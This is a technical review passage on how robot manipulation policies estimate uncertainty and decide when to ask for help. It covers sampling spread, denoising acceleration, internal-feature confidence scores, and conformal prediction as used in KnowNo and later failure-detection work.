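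Marking every step takes a lot of expert time. Karli and colleagues also trained a network using only whether each episode succeeded, which takes much less time to label. This network rarely interrupted successful episodes, but it found only 19% of the marked steps in familiar set-ups.

### Sampling several motions, or training several policies

Diffusion and flow-matching policies have no token probabilities, but they can generate several chunks from the same image. One measure of their spread is the average distance between K samples:

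spread = 2 ÷ (K(K − 1)) × Σ_{i<j} ‖aᵢ − aⱼ‖

In the box example, two samples from a policy that goes left or right with equal probability are 1 apart on average, since they differ by 2 half the time. Samples from a policy that always goes right are 0 apart.

Estimating uncertainty from repeated samples takes time. In *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty*, Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues (2026) measured 68 milliseconds for π0.5 to generate one chunk and 583 milliseconds for a method that samples 20 chunks and calculates their entropy.

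An ensemble is a set of separately trained copies of the policy. For M flow-matching copies, a simple measure of disagreement is

disagreement = (1 ÷ M) Σₘ ‖vₘ − v̄‖²

where vₘ is what copy m predicts for the same image and partly refined action, and v̄ is the average prediction. If all the copies have learned that operators go left half the time, they make nearly the same prediction and disagreement is low, even though each copy's samples spread widely. On an unfamiliar image, training has given the copies no particular reason to agree. Disagreement is therefore closer to epistemic uncertainty than spread is, but training and running several large policies is expensive.

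### The shape of the path from noise to action

Another method needs less computation and uses the steps by which a flow-matching policy turns noise into an action. If only one action fits the image, a perfectly trained policy moves from the noise to that action in a straight line at constant speed. If several actions fit, the path bends on its way to one of them.

Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, measure the bending with a score they call denoising acceleration:

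accel = T × Σ ‖vₜ − vₜ₋₁‖ ÷ Σ ‖vₜ‖

Here vₜ is the velocity at step t and T is the number of steps. In the 50/50 box example, a sample that started at 0.5 first drifted towards the box and then turned towards +1. Its ten steps give a score of about 2.6. If every operator had gone right, the sample would have moved to +1 in ten equal steps, and the score would be zero. The policy already computes these velocities, so calculating the score takes no extra runs of the network.

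Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, ranking situations by denoising acceleration gave roughly the same order as ranking them by the spread of many samples. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.38 to 0.83.

The team then used it to detect failures in four VLAs on two benchmarks. They kept a running total that grows when the score stays above its usual level:

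Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − μ − k)

Here zₜ is the current score, μ is the average score in successful episodes, and k is a margin that absorbs small fluctuations. The robot raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The team used 50 successful episodes to set this threshold so that false alarms would occur about 10% of the time. The table shows the share of failures that each method detected.

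| Method | What it needs | Average over eight settings | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising acceleration | The policy's ordinary output | 66% | 40–87% |
| SAFE (classifier on internal features) | Labelled successes and failures | 68% | 23–83% |
| STAC (new chunks compared with the previous one) | 32 samples per decision | 60% | 6–90% |
| ACE (spread of sampled motions) | 32 samples per decision | 55% | 25–85% |
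| RND-OE (unfamiliarity of the observation) | Successful episodes | 40% | 20–63% |

STAC fell to 6% where the policy executed every action in a chunk before generating the next chunk, which left no overlap between chunks to compare. SAFE was trained on only 16 successes and 16 failures, so it might do better with more.

These detection rates are useful but not high enough for a robot to rely on. Suppose a robot succeeds in 900 of 1,000 episodes, and its detector catches 66% of failures with false alarms in 10% of successes. The detector raises 66 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so 42% of its alarms are correct. Of the 844 episodes without an alarm, 34 (4%) fail. In the kitchen example, 4% was the threshold for asking about a china mug, so the robot would barely be justified in acting even without an alarm.

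The alarms came 17 to 34 chunks before the end of a failed episode, but failed episodes run until the time limit, so an alarm can come well before the end and still come after the mistake. In one example, a pitcher slipped out of the gripper at around the 21st chunk. Denoising acceleration then rose sharply, and the alarm followed several chunks later. An alarm at that point could stop the robot from fumbling until time runs out, but it is too late to prevent the drop.

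### Scores from inside the network

Another approach is to check whether the network's internal features resemble those from successful demonstrations. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does this by training a small network to predict coin flips.

Each step of each demonstration gets its own list of random values, each either +1 or −1. If a situation occurs only once, the small network can memorise its list. If it occurs n times, with a different list each time, the best prediction is the average of those lists, and the mean square of the entries in that average is about 1/n. This mean square is the score, so a situation that appears 100 times scores about 0.01 and a rare one scores close to 1.

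The score also depends on the step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but suspicious after a lift. A formula with two parameters, fitted on a small set of successful and failed episodes, converts the score into a probability of success.

These are the results for π0.5 halfway through an episode, averaged over three sets of LIBERO tasks:

| Method | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
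|---|---|---|---|
| Same success rate every time | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| Logistic regression on the features | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.731 |
| DeepSVDD (learns what successful features look like) | 0.057 | 0.096 | 0.571 |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.876 |

The constant has the best calibration error but cannot identify failures. VLAConf has the worst calibration error of the four but ranks failures best. It also adds almost no computing time, whereas averaging over paraphrases took about 11 times as long per estimate on a token-based model.

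The high AUROC may partly reflect elapsed time. On that token-based model, VLAConf's Brier score improved from 0.161 before the robot moved to 0.107 halfway through. Without the step number, it improved only from 0.169 to 0.166. Huang and colleagues conclude that a score has to account for the stage of the task. But for successful episodes, "halfway" meant half the time to completion. Failed episodes usually last longer, so the step number could also help by indicating that the robot is taking longer than a successful episode usually does.

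A test of handing over control supports the same conclusion. On one set of tasks, π0.5 alone succeeded in 88.7% of 300 episodes. Success rose to 94.7% when low VLAConf scores triggered a short handover to an expert policy in 10% of episodes, compared with 89.7% when about as many handovers were made at random. The advantage disappeared with more handovers. VLAConf reached 92.0% with handovers in 30% of episodes, while a rule that handed over at a fixed time reached 94.0% with handovers in 27.3%, though this difference in success is within the range of chance. The choice of episodes for VLAConf's handovers also relied on recordings of complete runs, which a robot would not have during a run.

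Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026), in *Act, Think or Abstain*, use internal features to decide before the robot moves at all. They model the features of successful episodes as three clusters and measure how far a new scene is from the nearest one:

D(z) = min_k √((z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (z − μ_k))

Here z contains the new scene's features, μ_k is the centre of cluster k, and Σ_k describes how much the cluster varies in each direction. A difference of 6 units counts as 3 if the cluster typically varies by 2 in that direction. A small network uses the distance to choose between acting, reasoning further and abstaining.

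With SmolVLA, features from the images alone scored 84.3 on a measure that combines missed and false detections, where 100 is perfect. Features from the instruction alone scored 54.8, and combining the two raised the score only to 85.8, so the images evidently carry most of the useful information. But the training data also included scenes from other robot datasets, so some of the images' advantage may come from recognising which dataset a scene belongs to. The team also created the examples for "reasoning further" by blending the features of successes and failures, and these blends may be easier to recognise than real borderline cases.

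In simulation, 641 of the system's 682 abstentions prevented a failure, and on a real arm 34 of 40 did. In the simulated tests with moved objects or changed tasks, SmolVLA almost never succeeded on its own, and the system abstained in 236 of 240 episodes. But the system decides whether to abstain only once, at the start of an episode, so it can't react to a camera that fails later.

### Using the score to replan, reason or look again

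A robot can also respond to uncertainty without stopping. When Izzo and colleagues' system reasons further, a vision-language model describes the scene and breaks the task into smaller goals. The system adds this text to the instruction and recalculates the distance. If the scene still doesn't count as familiar, the robot abstains. This approach raised success on the real arm from 36.7% to 50.0% in scenes with unfamiliar objects added.

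Ben-Ami and colleagues use uncertainty to decide how much of a chunk to execute. Their score estimates how much the final action could still vary, given the partly refined action:

U = σ² ÷ (1 − σ) × (n + σ div v)

Here σ is the share of noise that remains and n is the number of values in the chunk. When nearby paths converge on the same action, the divergence, div v, is strongly negative, which makes U small. The team calculates U for each action in the chunk, and the robot stops and replans at the point where the average rises most steeply. This took 204 milliseconds per chunk, about a third as long as sampling 20 chunks.

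With objects moved from their usual places, π0.5 succeeded in 49.2% of simulated episodes using this method, 48.7% using sampled entropy and 47.2% when it always executed ten actions, so the gains were small. In a more varied set of kitchen tasks, the method reached 52.3%. Sampled entropy reached only 47.1%, which was worse than using no uncertainty measure and always executing 25 actions (51.8%).

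*SCALE* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses a token policy's uncertainty to adjust both the robot's motion and how the policy processes images. It measures uncertainty by whether the policy's probabilities are closer to complete certainty in one token or to an even spread over all tokens. When uncertainty is high, the policy chooses its tokens more randomly. When uncertainty rises above its recent average, the vision network spreads its attention more widely over the next image. The method needs no extra training and runs the policy only once per decision. *SCALE* reports consistent improvements in simulation and on real robots.

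Choosing actions more randomly doesn't make a robot more cautious. It may help the robot get past a poor first choice, but it could also produce a worse motion near a wine glass. Looking more widely at the same image also can't recover what glare has hidden.

### When the spread of motions doesn't match the risk

These methods mostly assume that a policy with a wide range of possible actions is more likely to fail. But the range can also be wide because several actions would work. When π0.5 had to put two moka pots on a stove, it could start with either. Ben-Ami and colleagues found that sampled entropy was much higher on this task than on others, while their own score was only modestly higher. The policy reached 75% success with either measure, but it replanned 14.7% less often with theirs.

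The team calculates the score when 10% of the noise remains. In the box example, a sample heading right is by then almost certain to end at +1, so the remaining uncertainty is close to zero, even though another sample might have gone left. The score therefore stays low when the choice between sides is harmless, but it would also stay low when the ambiguity is real. If an invisible pane of glass blocked one side, the policy could head straight for it with the same low score.

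The opposite mismatch, in which the policy's actions vary little but the task fails, is more dangerous. In one of Rao and colleagues' tests, the robot was meant to turn off a burner but turned on a different one. Denoising acceleration stayed low throughout. They think the error came from the part of the network that interprets the instruction, so sampling more motions would probably have produced the same mistake. They also missed failures on tasks that need precision, such as pressing a small microwave button, where success and failure differ too little to affect the score much.

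Some earlier results suggest that a policy's actions often have low spread when it fails. The robots in Chen and colleagues' study varied their actions least when they were stuck. The diffusion policy that He and colleagues trained to grasp a cup replayed a recorded grasp even when one of its cameras showed a cat. A policy that has memorised one motion can have almost no spread and still be wrong. An ensemble might not reveal the error if all its copies replay the same motion.

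False alarms can still be informative. Many of those in Rao and colleagues' study came from episodes in which the robot dropped something and recovered, or paused to find an object that was out of sight. The simulator counted these episodes as successes, but a person nearby might have wanted to know about the drop or the pause.

### Do the scores rise when the camera image is bad?

A policy's own signals do predict failure in some tests, but the evidence is limited. Keller and colleagues altered the observations at the start of an episode and compared how easily several scores detected each change with how much the change reduced the success rate. The rank correlation was 0.75 to 0.79 for three of the scores, so the more harmful changes were generally easier to detect. But mild image noise raised some scores without reducing success, so a robot that stopped whenever those scores rose would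 have abandoned tasks it could complete.

Lee and colleagues' tests showed that disagreement between successive plans also rises when blur or fog begins. They set their method's trigger using 20 episodes with clean images, so a robot would not need examples of every fault in advance. However, they did not test whether the disagreement predicts failure.

Huang and colleagues tested VLAConf with altered camera positions, lighting and image noise. With noise, π0.5 succeeded in only 20.7% of episodes. VLAConf's Brier score before the robot moved was 0.164, the same as for a constant estimate of 20.7%. Halfway through the episode, it was 0.046, though elapsed time may again have contributed. The team refitted the conversion to a probability for each altered benchmark, using outcomes from that benchmark. The results therefore don't show whether confidence would fall without refitting if a working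 camera suddenly became noisy.

Kang and colleagues found that networks often drift towards their average training answer on unfamiliar input. In VLAConf, the training answers are coin flips that average close to zero, and a prediction near zero indicates a very familiar situation. A strange enough image might therefore be scored as familiar, unless the design prevents it. This is speculation, but a test with black frames could check it.

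Some uncertainty scores may not respond to changes in the input at all. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) kept the images the same and made the instructions vaguer. Success fell, but with the policy's ordinary action-generating network, every uncertainty score stayed nearly constant. After the team modified that network, most of the scores rose as the instructions became vaguer. The information was available inside the policy, but the usual scores didn't reflect it. Something similar could happen with images.

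A frozen camera is probably harder to detect than noise or fog, because each frame looks normal. When Suh and colleagues froze the wrist camera, the policy's commands were almost unchanged for the first second, so a score based on a single image would probably rise little. By the time the arm's position no longer matched the picture, the robot could already be pushing something. A score that also uses joint readings might rise sooner, but comparing consecutive frames would detect the fault within two frames, without estimating uncertainty.

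## How does conformal prediction decide when a robot should ask for help?

Conformal prediction gives a robot a set of options it can't rule out, and the robot asks for help unless the set contains exactly one option. Held-out examples determine how probable an option must be to stay in the set. The set then contains the right option at a chosen rate, such as 90%, but only on average across scenarios similar to the held-out examples.

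A policy's own scores don't come with a guaranteed error rate. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) present conformal prediction as a way to turn any rough measure of uncertainty into a rigorous one. Its best-known use in robotics is on a planner that chooses between steps described in words, not on the policy that moves the arm.

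### From 19 scenarios to a threshold

Suppose a language model plans for a kitchen robot. For each instruction, it lists a few possible next steps and gives each one a probability. The designers want the set of steps the robot keeps from this list to include the right one in at least 90% of new scenarios, so the permitted error rate α is 10%.

They collect n = 19 scenarios that the model did not see in training and record the right step for each. Then they calculate a nonconformity score for each scenario:

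s = 1 − (the probability that the model gave to the right step)

If the model gave the right step a probability of 0.7, the score is 0.3. If it gave it only 0.05, the score is 0.95, so high scores mark the scenarios where the model did badly.

The designers sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. Here that is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.8. In a new scenario, the prediction set contains every step that would score 0.8 or less, meaning those with a probability of at least 0.2.

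Suppose a user says "put the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. If the model gives 0.48 to the step using the plastic bowl and 0.44 to the step using the metal bowl, both stay in the set, and the other steps, which share the remaining 0.08, drop out. Because the set contains two steps, the robot asks which bowl the user means.

If the model instead gives the metal bowl 0.97, the set has only one step, and the robot puts metal in the microwave without asking. The procedure cannot detect that this particular score is wrong.

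### Why the right step is usually in the set

If someone later worked out the right step for the new scenario, that step would have a score too. If the new scenario is just like the other 19, this score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking (ignoring ties). The right step drops out of the set only if its score is larger than the 18th smallest of the old scores, which would put it in 19th or 20th place. The chance of that is 2/20, so the right step stays in the set with probability 18/20, or 90%.

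The rule uses n + 1 because the new scenario also takes a place in the ranking. If the designers used the 17th smallest of the 19 scores, which is about 90% of the way up the list, the probability would be only 17/20, or 85%.

"Just like the other 19" means that the scenarios are exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) gives this as the key assumption. Independent random draws from the same kitchens and users satisfy it. A request in a workshop would violate it if all 19 scenarios came from kitchens. Scenarios from the model's training data would not work either, because the model has probably learned to give their right steps unusually high probabilities.

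The argument assumes nothing about the quality of the model. Suppose the model is often confidently wrong and gives the right step a probability of only 0.02 in three of the 19 scenarios. The three largest scores are then 0.98, so the threshold is 0.98 and every step with a probability of at least 0.02 stays in the set. If the metal bowl has a probability of 0.97, the robot still asks for help as long as the plastic bowl has at least 0.02. The robot therefore asks more often when the model is frequently overconfident. If overconfidence is rare, the resulting mistakes fit within the 10%. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the guarantee holds even if the scores are random noise, although the sets are then useless.

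Nineteen scenarios are enough to illustrate the calculation but too few for a 1% error rate. The threshold would have to be the 20th score, since 20 × 0.99 rounds up to 20, but there are only 19. The robot would then have to keep every option and always ask for help. Avoiding this requires at least 99 scenarios.

The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 19 scenarios that the designers might have collected. If the model happened to do well on the set they collected, the threshold will be too strict. A formula from Angelopoulos and Bates gives about an 8% chance that the true rate is below 80%. With 1,000 scenarios, the true rate is typically between 88% and 92%.

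### KnowNo

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied conformal prediction to language-based robot planning with a system called KnowNo. An object detector, or in some tests the experimenters, lists the objects in the scene. A language model takes this list and the user's instruction and generates four different options for the next step. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and shuffles all five.

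The model is then asked for the letter of the right option, and the probabilities of the five letters serve as its confidence in the five steps. The team used letters instead of whole sentences because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length. On instructions with vague numbers, such as "a few blocks", the robot asked for help 79% of the time with letters and every time with whole sentences.

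If the prediction set does not contain exactly one option, the robot shows the set to a person. The person picks the right step or, if it isn't in the set, stops the robot. If the right answer is "an option not listed here", the person says what to do instead. If the person is reliable, the plan fails only when the right option is missing from the set, so a guarantee on how often the set contains the right option is also a guarantee on how often the plan succeeds.

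Some requests have several right answers, such as "bring me a bag of chips" when there are three bags. For these requests, Ren and colleagues calculate the score from the acceptable step with the highest probability. The set has to include that step but not the other acceptable ones, so the robot can fetch a bag without asking.

They calibrated with 400 scenarios, which took about an hour and a half to label for single decisions and four hours for longer tasks. They also wanted the promised success rate to hold for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn, not just on average. By the same formula for variation, promising 85% then requires calibrating for about 89%.

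### Tasks with several steps

Sorting three objects takes three decisions, and a separate 90% guarantee for each would be too weak for the whole task. If the errors were independent, the robot would get all three right only 0.9³ = 73% of the time. The decisions are also not exchangeable, because the robot's first action changes the scene for the second decision.

Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one scenario and score it by its worst step:

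s = 1 − minₜ pₜ

Here pₜ is the probability that the model assigns to the right action at step t. If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the task's score is 0.7. The threshold comes from the sorted task scores in the same way as before.

During a new task, the robot can apply the same threshold at each step without seeing the later steps, because all three probabilities meet the threshold exactly when the lowest one does. At a 10% error rate, the right action therefore stays in the set at every step in at least 90% of tasks.

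The calibration tasks contain only right actions, so a wrong action would take the robot into situations that the calibration did not cover. This doesn't break the guarantee, because a task with a wrong action already counts as a failure. Before the first wrong action, the robot is still in situations that the calibration covered, because it has taken only right actions, with a person's help where necessary.

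Calibrating on whole tasks makes the robot ask for help more often than calibrating on single steps. Each task's score comes from its hardest step, so the threshold is more lenient and more options stay in the set, even at easy steps.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) cautions that exchangeability is less plausible when decisions come in sequence. Scoring each task as a whole handles this problem within a task, but new tasks must still resemble the calibration tasks. That might change if, for example, an owner gradually learns to give the robot shorter instructions.

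### How much help KnowNo needed

The first tests used a simulated arm that moved coloured blocks and bowls. The instructions were vague about an object's name or colour, how many objects to move, or where to put them. The target was 85% success, with 200 trials for each kind of vagueness. KnowNo came closer to the target overall than any of the alternatives. It asked for help on 18% of instructions with vague names or colours and 69% of those with vague positions.

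The main alternative, Simple Set, uses the same probabilities without calibration. It adds options from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a chosen level. For tests on real robots, the researchers set this level so that Simple Set matched KnowNo's rate of correct plans in simulation. They could then compare how much help each method needed.

In one of these tests, an arm sorted three toy foods according to a simulated person's tastes, and the planner had information about only some of them. In the other, a mobile robot handled requests in an office kitchen, including ambiguous and potentially unsafe ones.

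| Task | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | No help | 41% | 38% | never |
| Office kitchen (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | No help | 62% | 51% | never |

Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the baselines across their experiments. These appear to be percentage points, since they describe the drop from 72% to 58% as 14%. KnowNo still asked for help at least once in 92% of the food-sorting trials, because its planner was right only 41% of the time by itself and could not reach 75% without many questions.

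The team also tried GPT-3.5 as the planner for the office kitchen, without running the robot. It tended to be biased towards the answer letters D and E, whatever they stood for. Its plans were still correct 87% of the time, but it needed help with 86% of tasks, so the calibration made up for a worse model by triggering more requests for help.

### What the guarantee leaves out

In the office kitchen, the robot's plans met the 85% target, but it completed only 76% of its tasks. The guarantee assumes the robot can carry out whichever step the planner chooses, but the robot's motions succeeded only about 86% of the time. Most of these motions came from a visuomotor policy called RT-1. KnowNo could ask for help only with choosing a step, such as which bowl to pick up, and not with whether RT-1's grasp would work.

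The guarantee also assumes that the text describes the scene correctly. In the food-sorting test, the object detector often confused dark items such as the toy peanut butter and the meat patty, so the team avoided putting them in the same scene. In a real kitchen, similar-looking items could appear together, and the planner could assign high confidence to a step involving an object that isn't there.

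The robot's success also depends on the person answering correctly. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) points out that KnowNo assumes correct answers and therefore does nothing to make its questions easy to answer. In the office kitchen, the robot asked for help on 67% of tasks. If people answered one question in twenty wrongly, this alone could lower the success rate by about three percentage points.

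Even when all these assumptions hold, the guarantee applies only to the average across cases. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example of two groups that make up 90% and 10% of cases. If the prediction set always contains the right answer for the larger group and never for the smaller one, the overall rate is exactly 90%. A kitchen robot could likewise meet the guarantee while getting every request about the microwave wrong.

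A guarantee for each individual scene would be better, but *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that this is impossible without further assumptions about the data. Designers can instead calibrate separately for groups they define in advance, such as requests that involve heat. Each group then needs enough held-out scenarios of its own.

The average also combines cases in which the robot asks for help with cases in which it acts alone. Of all the office kitchen tasks, KnowNo acted without help in 33% and had a wrong plan in 13%. If all the wrong plans were unassisted, 39% of its unassisted plans were wrong (13 ÷ 33). The true share may be much lower, but the 85% guarantee doesn't set a tighter limit. An owner deciding whether to leave the room would probably care more about the error rate for unassisted plans than about the overall rate.

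A robot that acts without asking for help can be right by luck. In one example from Ren and colleagues, the robot was told to put the soda in the drawer, but there were two drawers. KnowNo's prediction set contained only a step that used the top drawer, which they attribute to the language model's bias towards top drawers. The person did mean the top drawer, but if they had meant the middle one, the robot would still have used the top one without asking.

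### Harder instructions

In *AmbiK* (2025), Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues suspected that KnowNo's results depended on its simple test instructions. They first repeated the office-kitchen planning test with GPT-3.5 and got results similar to the original, with 79% success and requests for help on 80% of tasks. They then wrote 1,000 pairs of longer kitchen tasks, each with a clear version ("pour it into a ceramic mug") and an ambiguous one ("pour it into a mug", with several mugs available).

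KnowNo and two other conformal methods did poorly on these tasks. Depending on the language model, the robot usually asked for help either almost every time or almost never, whether or not the instruction was ambiguous. The GPT models in particular gave their first choice so much more probability than the rest that the set typically had one option. A simpler method, in which the model labels its own answer "certain" or "uncertain", matched the user's intention more often in most cases.

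This is consistent with KnowNo's guarantee. Ivanova and colleagues checked whether the set contained key words from the intended action, whereas the guarantee also counts a set as correct if it contains "an option not listed here" and the right step wasn't listed. But a robot can meet the guarantee and still ask for help at the wrong moments. The models tested were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models, so current models may be better at telling clear instructions from ambiguous ones.

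### Fewer questions, and questions that reflect costs

KnowNo calibrates a finished language model. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, instead train the model to produce smaller prediction sets. They add a penalty to the usual training loss, which applies when the right action is already in the set but a rival is in it too. In simplified form, the penalty is

max(0, p_rival − δ)

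where p_rival is the probability of the strongest wrong action and δ is the lowest probability that keeps an action in the set. If δ is 0.2 and the rival has 0.44, the penalty is 0.24, and training pushes the rival down towards 0.2. The team recalculates δ as the model changes. After training, the model goes through calibration as before, so the guarantee still applies.

They tested this with a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, which chose among six actions in a simulated grid of coloured keys, balls and boxes. Before any training, the model was so often confidently wrong that calibration kept all six actions at every step, so the robot always asked for help. After ordinary training, the robot asked at 12.7% of steps with a 95% target, and the added penalty reduced this to 9.7%. The share of missions that the robot planned without any help rose from 41.2% to 49.8%.

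In 80 missions with different objects and a smaller grid, the penalty lowered the help rate from 11.7% to 6.0%. The success rate stayed above 95%, although the guarantee no longer applied because these missions were not exchangeable with the calibration ones. This is encouraging, but the grid world gives the model an exact written description of where everything is. Training also can't remove real ambiguity. If the user might mean either bowl, proper calibration on data that includes such cases would keep both bowls in the prediction set, even if the model had learned to favour one.

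Another limitation of KnowNo is that it uses one error rate for every mistake, whether the robot fetches the wrong drink or puts metal in a microwave. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, argues that a guarantee about sets of options says nothing about what the resulting actions cost. Derner's system estimates the probabilities that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe. It then chooses to act, ask or refuse, whichever has the lowest expected loss. With Derner's chosen losses, the robot acts only if

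p_clear > 5 p_ambiguous + 2 p_impossible + 18 p_unsafe

Suppose an instruction is clear with a probability of 0.93, unsafe with 0.06 and ambiguous with 0.01. The right-hand side is 0.05 + 1.08 = 1.13, so the robot asks. A prediction set with a cutoff of 0.2 would contain only "clear", so the robot would act.

Derner fitted the system to 432 household instructions and tested it with three small language models, each with and without a short reasoning step. On new household instructions, the system's average loss was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for two kinds of prompt and an agent with no safeguard. The system carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests. Without refitting, it also worked for a factory arm and a delivery robot, but its advantage there was statistically significant in only nine of 18 comparisons.

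To achieve these improvements, the system queries the language model eleven times for each decision and gives up conformal prediction's guarantee, so its choices depend on how accurate its estimated probabilities are. Like KnowNo, it decides from a written description of the scene, so a black camera image could prompt a question only if it changed that description.

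## Does calibrated help-seeking work for motion policies and unfamiliar camera input?

Calibrated help-seeking has worked for motion policies in small tests where the scenes resembled the calibration data. When the camera view changes, the guarantee on the error rate no longer holds. The main tests so far involved moving the camera, cluttering the table or swapping the objects, but none of them used a black or frozen image.

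KnowNo calibrated the choice between steps described in words and assumed that the arm could carry out the chosen step. Researchers have since applied similar calibration to the motions themselves, either by choosing among motions that the policy proposes or by letting the policy run and raising an alarm when something looks wrong.

### Choosing between imagined outcomes

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* calibrates the choice between proposed motions. In one task, a Franka arm has to put a green cup into either the "clean" bin or the "dirty" bin, and the user might not say which.

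Before each phase of the task, the system draws ten action sequences from a diffusion policy. A world model, a network that predicts future camera images from the current image and a planned motion, then generates the images each sequence would lead to. One action chunk is too short to show where the cup will end up, so the system feeds the last predicted image back to the policy to get the next chunk, and repeats this until the sequence covers the whole grasp or placement.

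A vision-language model describes each imagined sequence in words, such as "the robot puts the cup in the left bin". The software merges descriptions that mean the same thing and adds the option "none of the above". Another vision-language model gives each option a probability, and a conformal threshold determines which options stay in the prediction set.

If the set contains one motion, the robot carries it out. If the set contains several options, the robot asks the user a question, rewrites the instruction to include the answer and checks the options again. If the set contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to steer the arm and correct the policy.

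Merging the descriptions removes many harmless differences between motions. A policy that can pass a box on either side produces a wide spread of motions, but if the cup lands in the same bin both ways, the robot doesn't need to ask for help. The method would still miss a hidden danger, such as a pane of glass on one side. If the camera image doesn't show the glass, the world model is unlikely to predict a collision with it.

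The system also scores its calibration cases more strictly than KnowNo did. When several options are acceptable, KnowNo used the most probable one, while *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* uses the least probable:

s = 1 − minₜ min_{y ∈ Yₜ} pₜ(y)

Here Yₜ is the set of all acceptable options at phase t. If both bins are acceptable and have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, KnowNo's score would be 0.4, while this score is 0.7. The higher score makes the threshold more lenient, so both bins tend to stay in the prediction set and the robot asks instead of guessing.

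Vision-language models tend to be overconfident when all ten motions do the same thing. To counter this, the system has the model list what the user might mean and then combines the possibilities:

p(option) = Σ_θ p(option | θ) p(θ)

where θ is a possible intention. Suppose a user wants a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten motions lead to the right-hand hole. If the model gives a 90% chance that the user is right-handed, the right-hand motion gets a probability of about 0.9 and "none of the above" gets about 0.1. With a cutoff below 0.1, both stay in the set and the robot asks. If the user turns out to be left-handed, none of the motions fits the rewritten instruction, and the robot asks for a correction.

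### What the questions achieved

The team calibrated the cup task with 80 pairs of starting scenes and instructions, half of them ambiguous, and set a target of 85%. They compared the system with Forewarn, an earlier method that also chooses between imagined outcomes but does not calibrate the choice. These are the results for 20 trials with ambiguous instructions:

| System | Right motion | Wrong motion | Justified request for help | Unnecessary request for help |
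|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forewarn | 50% | 40% | 0% | 10% |
| Calibrated, with questions | 65% | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| The same, after training on corrections | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Calibration and questions raised success by 15 percentage points, or only three trials. Wrong motions fell by more, from eight trials to two.

The team then used people's corrections to train a small network that adjusts the policy's motions. Success rose by another 15 points, but the number of trials with wrong motions rose from two to four, and the robot stopped asking for corrections entirely. These numbers are too small to establish a trend, but anyone who retrains a policy this way should check whether the robot asks less because it has become better at the task.

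The system needed less help than EnsembleDAgger, a method that asks for help when several copies of a policy disagree. On the cup task, a person intervened in 6% of time steps with the system and 16% with EnsembleDAgger. On a task in which the arm inserts a table leg into a hole, the figures were 5% and 26%. Copies of a policy can disagree about motions that would all succeed, so disagreement triggers many unnecessary requests.

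However, the team counted each question as one time step of intervention. On an arm that executes 20 actions per second, each question would count as only a twentieth of a second of a person's attention. The comparison shows that the system needs less physical correction, but it gives little information about how disruptive the questions are.

The guarantee also assumes that the world model predicts the future correctly and that the descriptions match its predictions. The test cases came from the same distribution as the calibration cases, with both cameras working. If the image were black, the world model might still generate a plausible picture of a cup landing in a bin, and the vision-language model would then evaluate a scene that doesn't exist.

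### Alarms on a running policy

An alarm tracks a score, such as how unusual the current observation is, and stops the robot or calls a person when the score passes a threshold. It doesn't require imagined outcomes. Designers usually set the threshold using successful runs.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets the threshold for each task at the highest score reached in any of 19 recorded successful runs. By the ranking argument behind conformal prediction, a new successful run of the same kind has a 5% chance of exceeding that threshold and causing a false alarm.

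A single threshold for the whole run can be too lenient, because a score that is normal during a difficult grasp might be alarming while the arm moves through empty space. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, let the threshold vary over time. Their method, FAIL-Detect, raises an alarm at time t if

scoreₜ > μₜ + hₜ

where μₜ is the average score at that point in successful runs and hₜ is a margin. Some of the successful runs set the average, and the others set the margin, so that at most 5% of new successes should ever cross the line.

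They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that triggered no alarm. With the best score for each test, it averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on a real two-armed robot that folded towels and wiped up spills. If exactly 5% of successes had triggered an alarm, 76% would mean that the alarm caught 57% of failures. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they chose the best score after seeing the results.

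*SAFE* (2025) presents the internal-feature classifier that Rao and colleagues later compared with denoising acceleration. A single classifier can cover many tasks. The SAFE team collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks on a real Franka arm, and kept three of the tasks out of the training data. The classifier's AUROC was 0.87 on the tasks it was trained on but only 0.64 on the other three. In simulation, its AUROC averaged 0.78 on unfamiliar tasks.

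The team set the alarm threshold on familiar tasks and tested it on unfamiliar ones. On three of five benchmarks, successful runs triggered more false alarms than the target allowed. The new tasks broke this guarantee even though the cameras were working normally.

### Handing over control and taking it back

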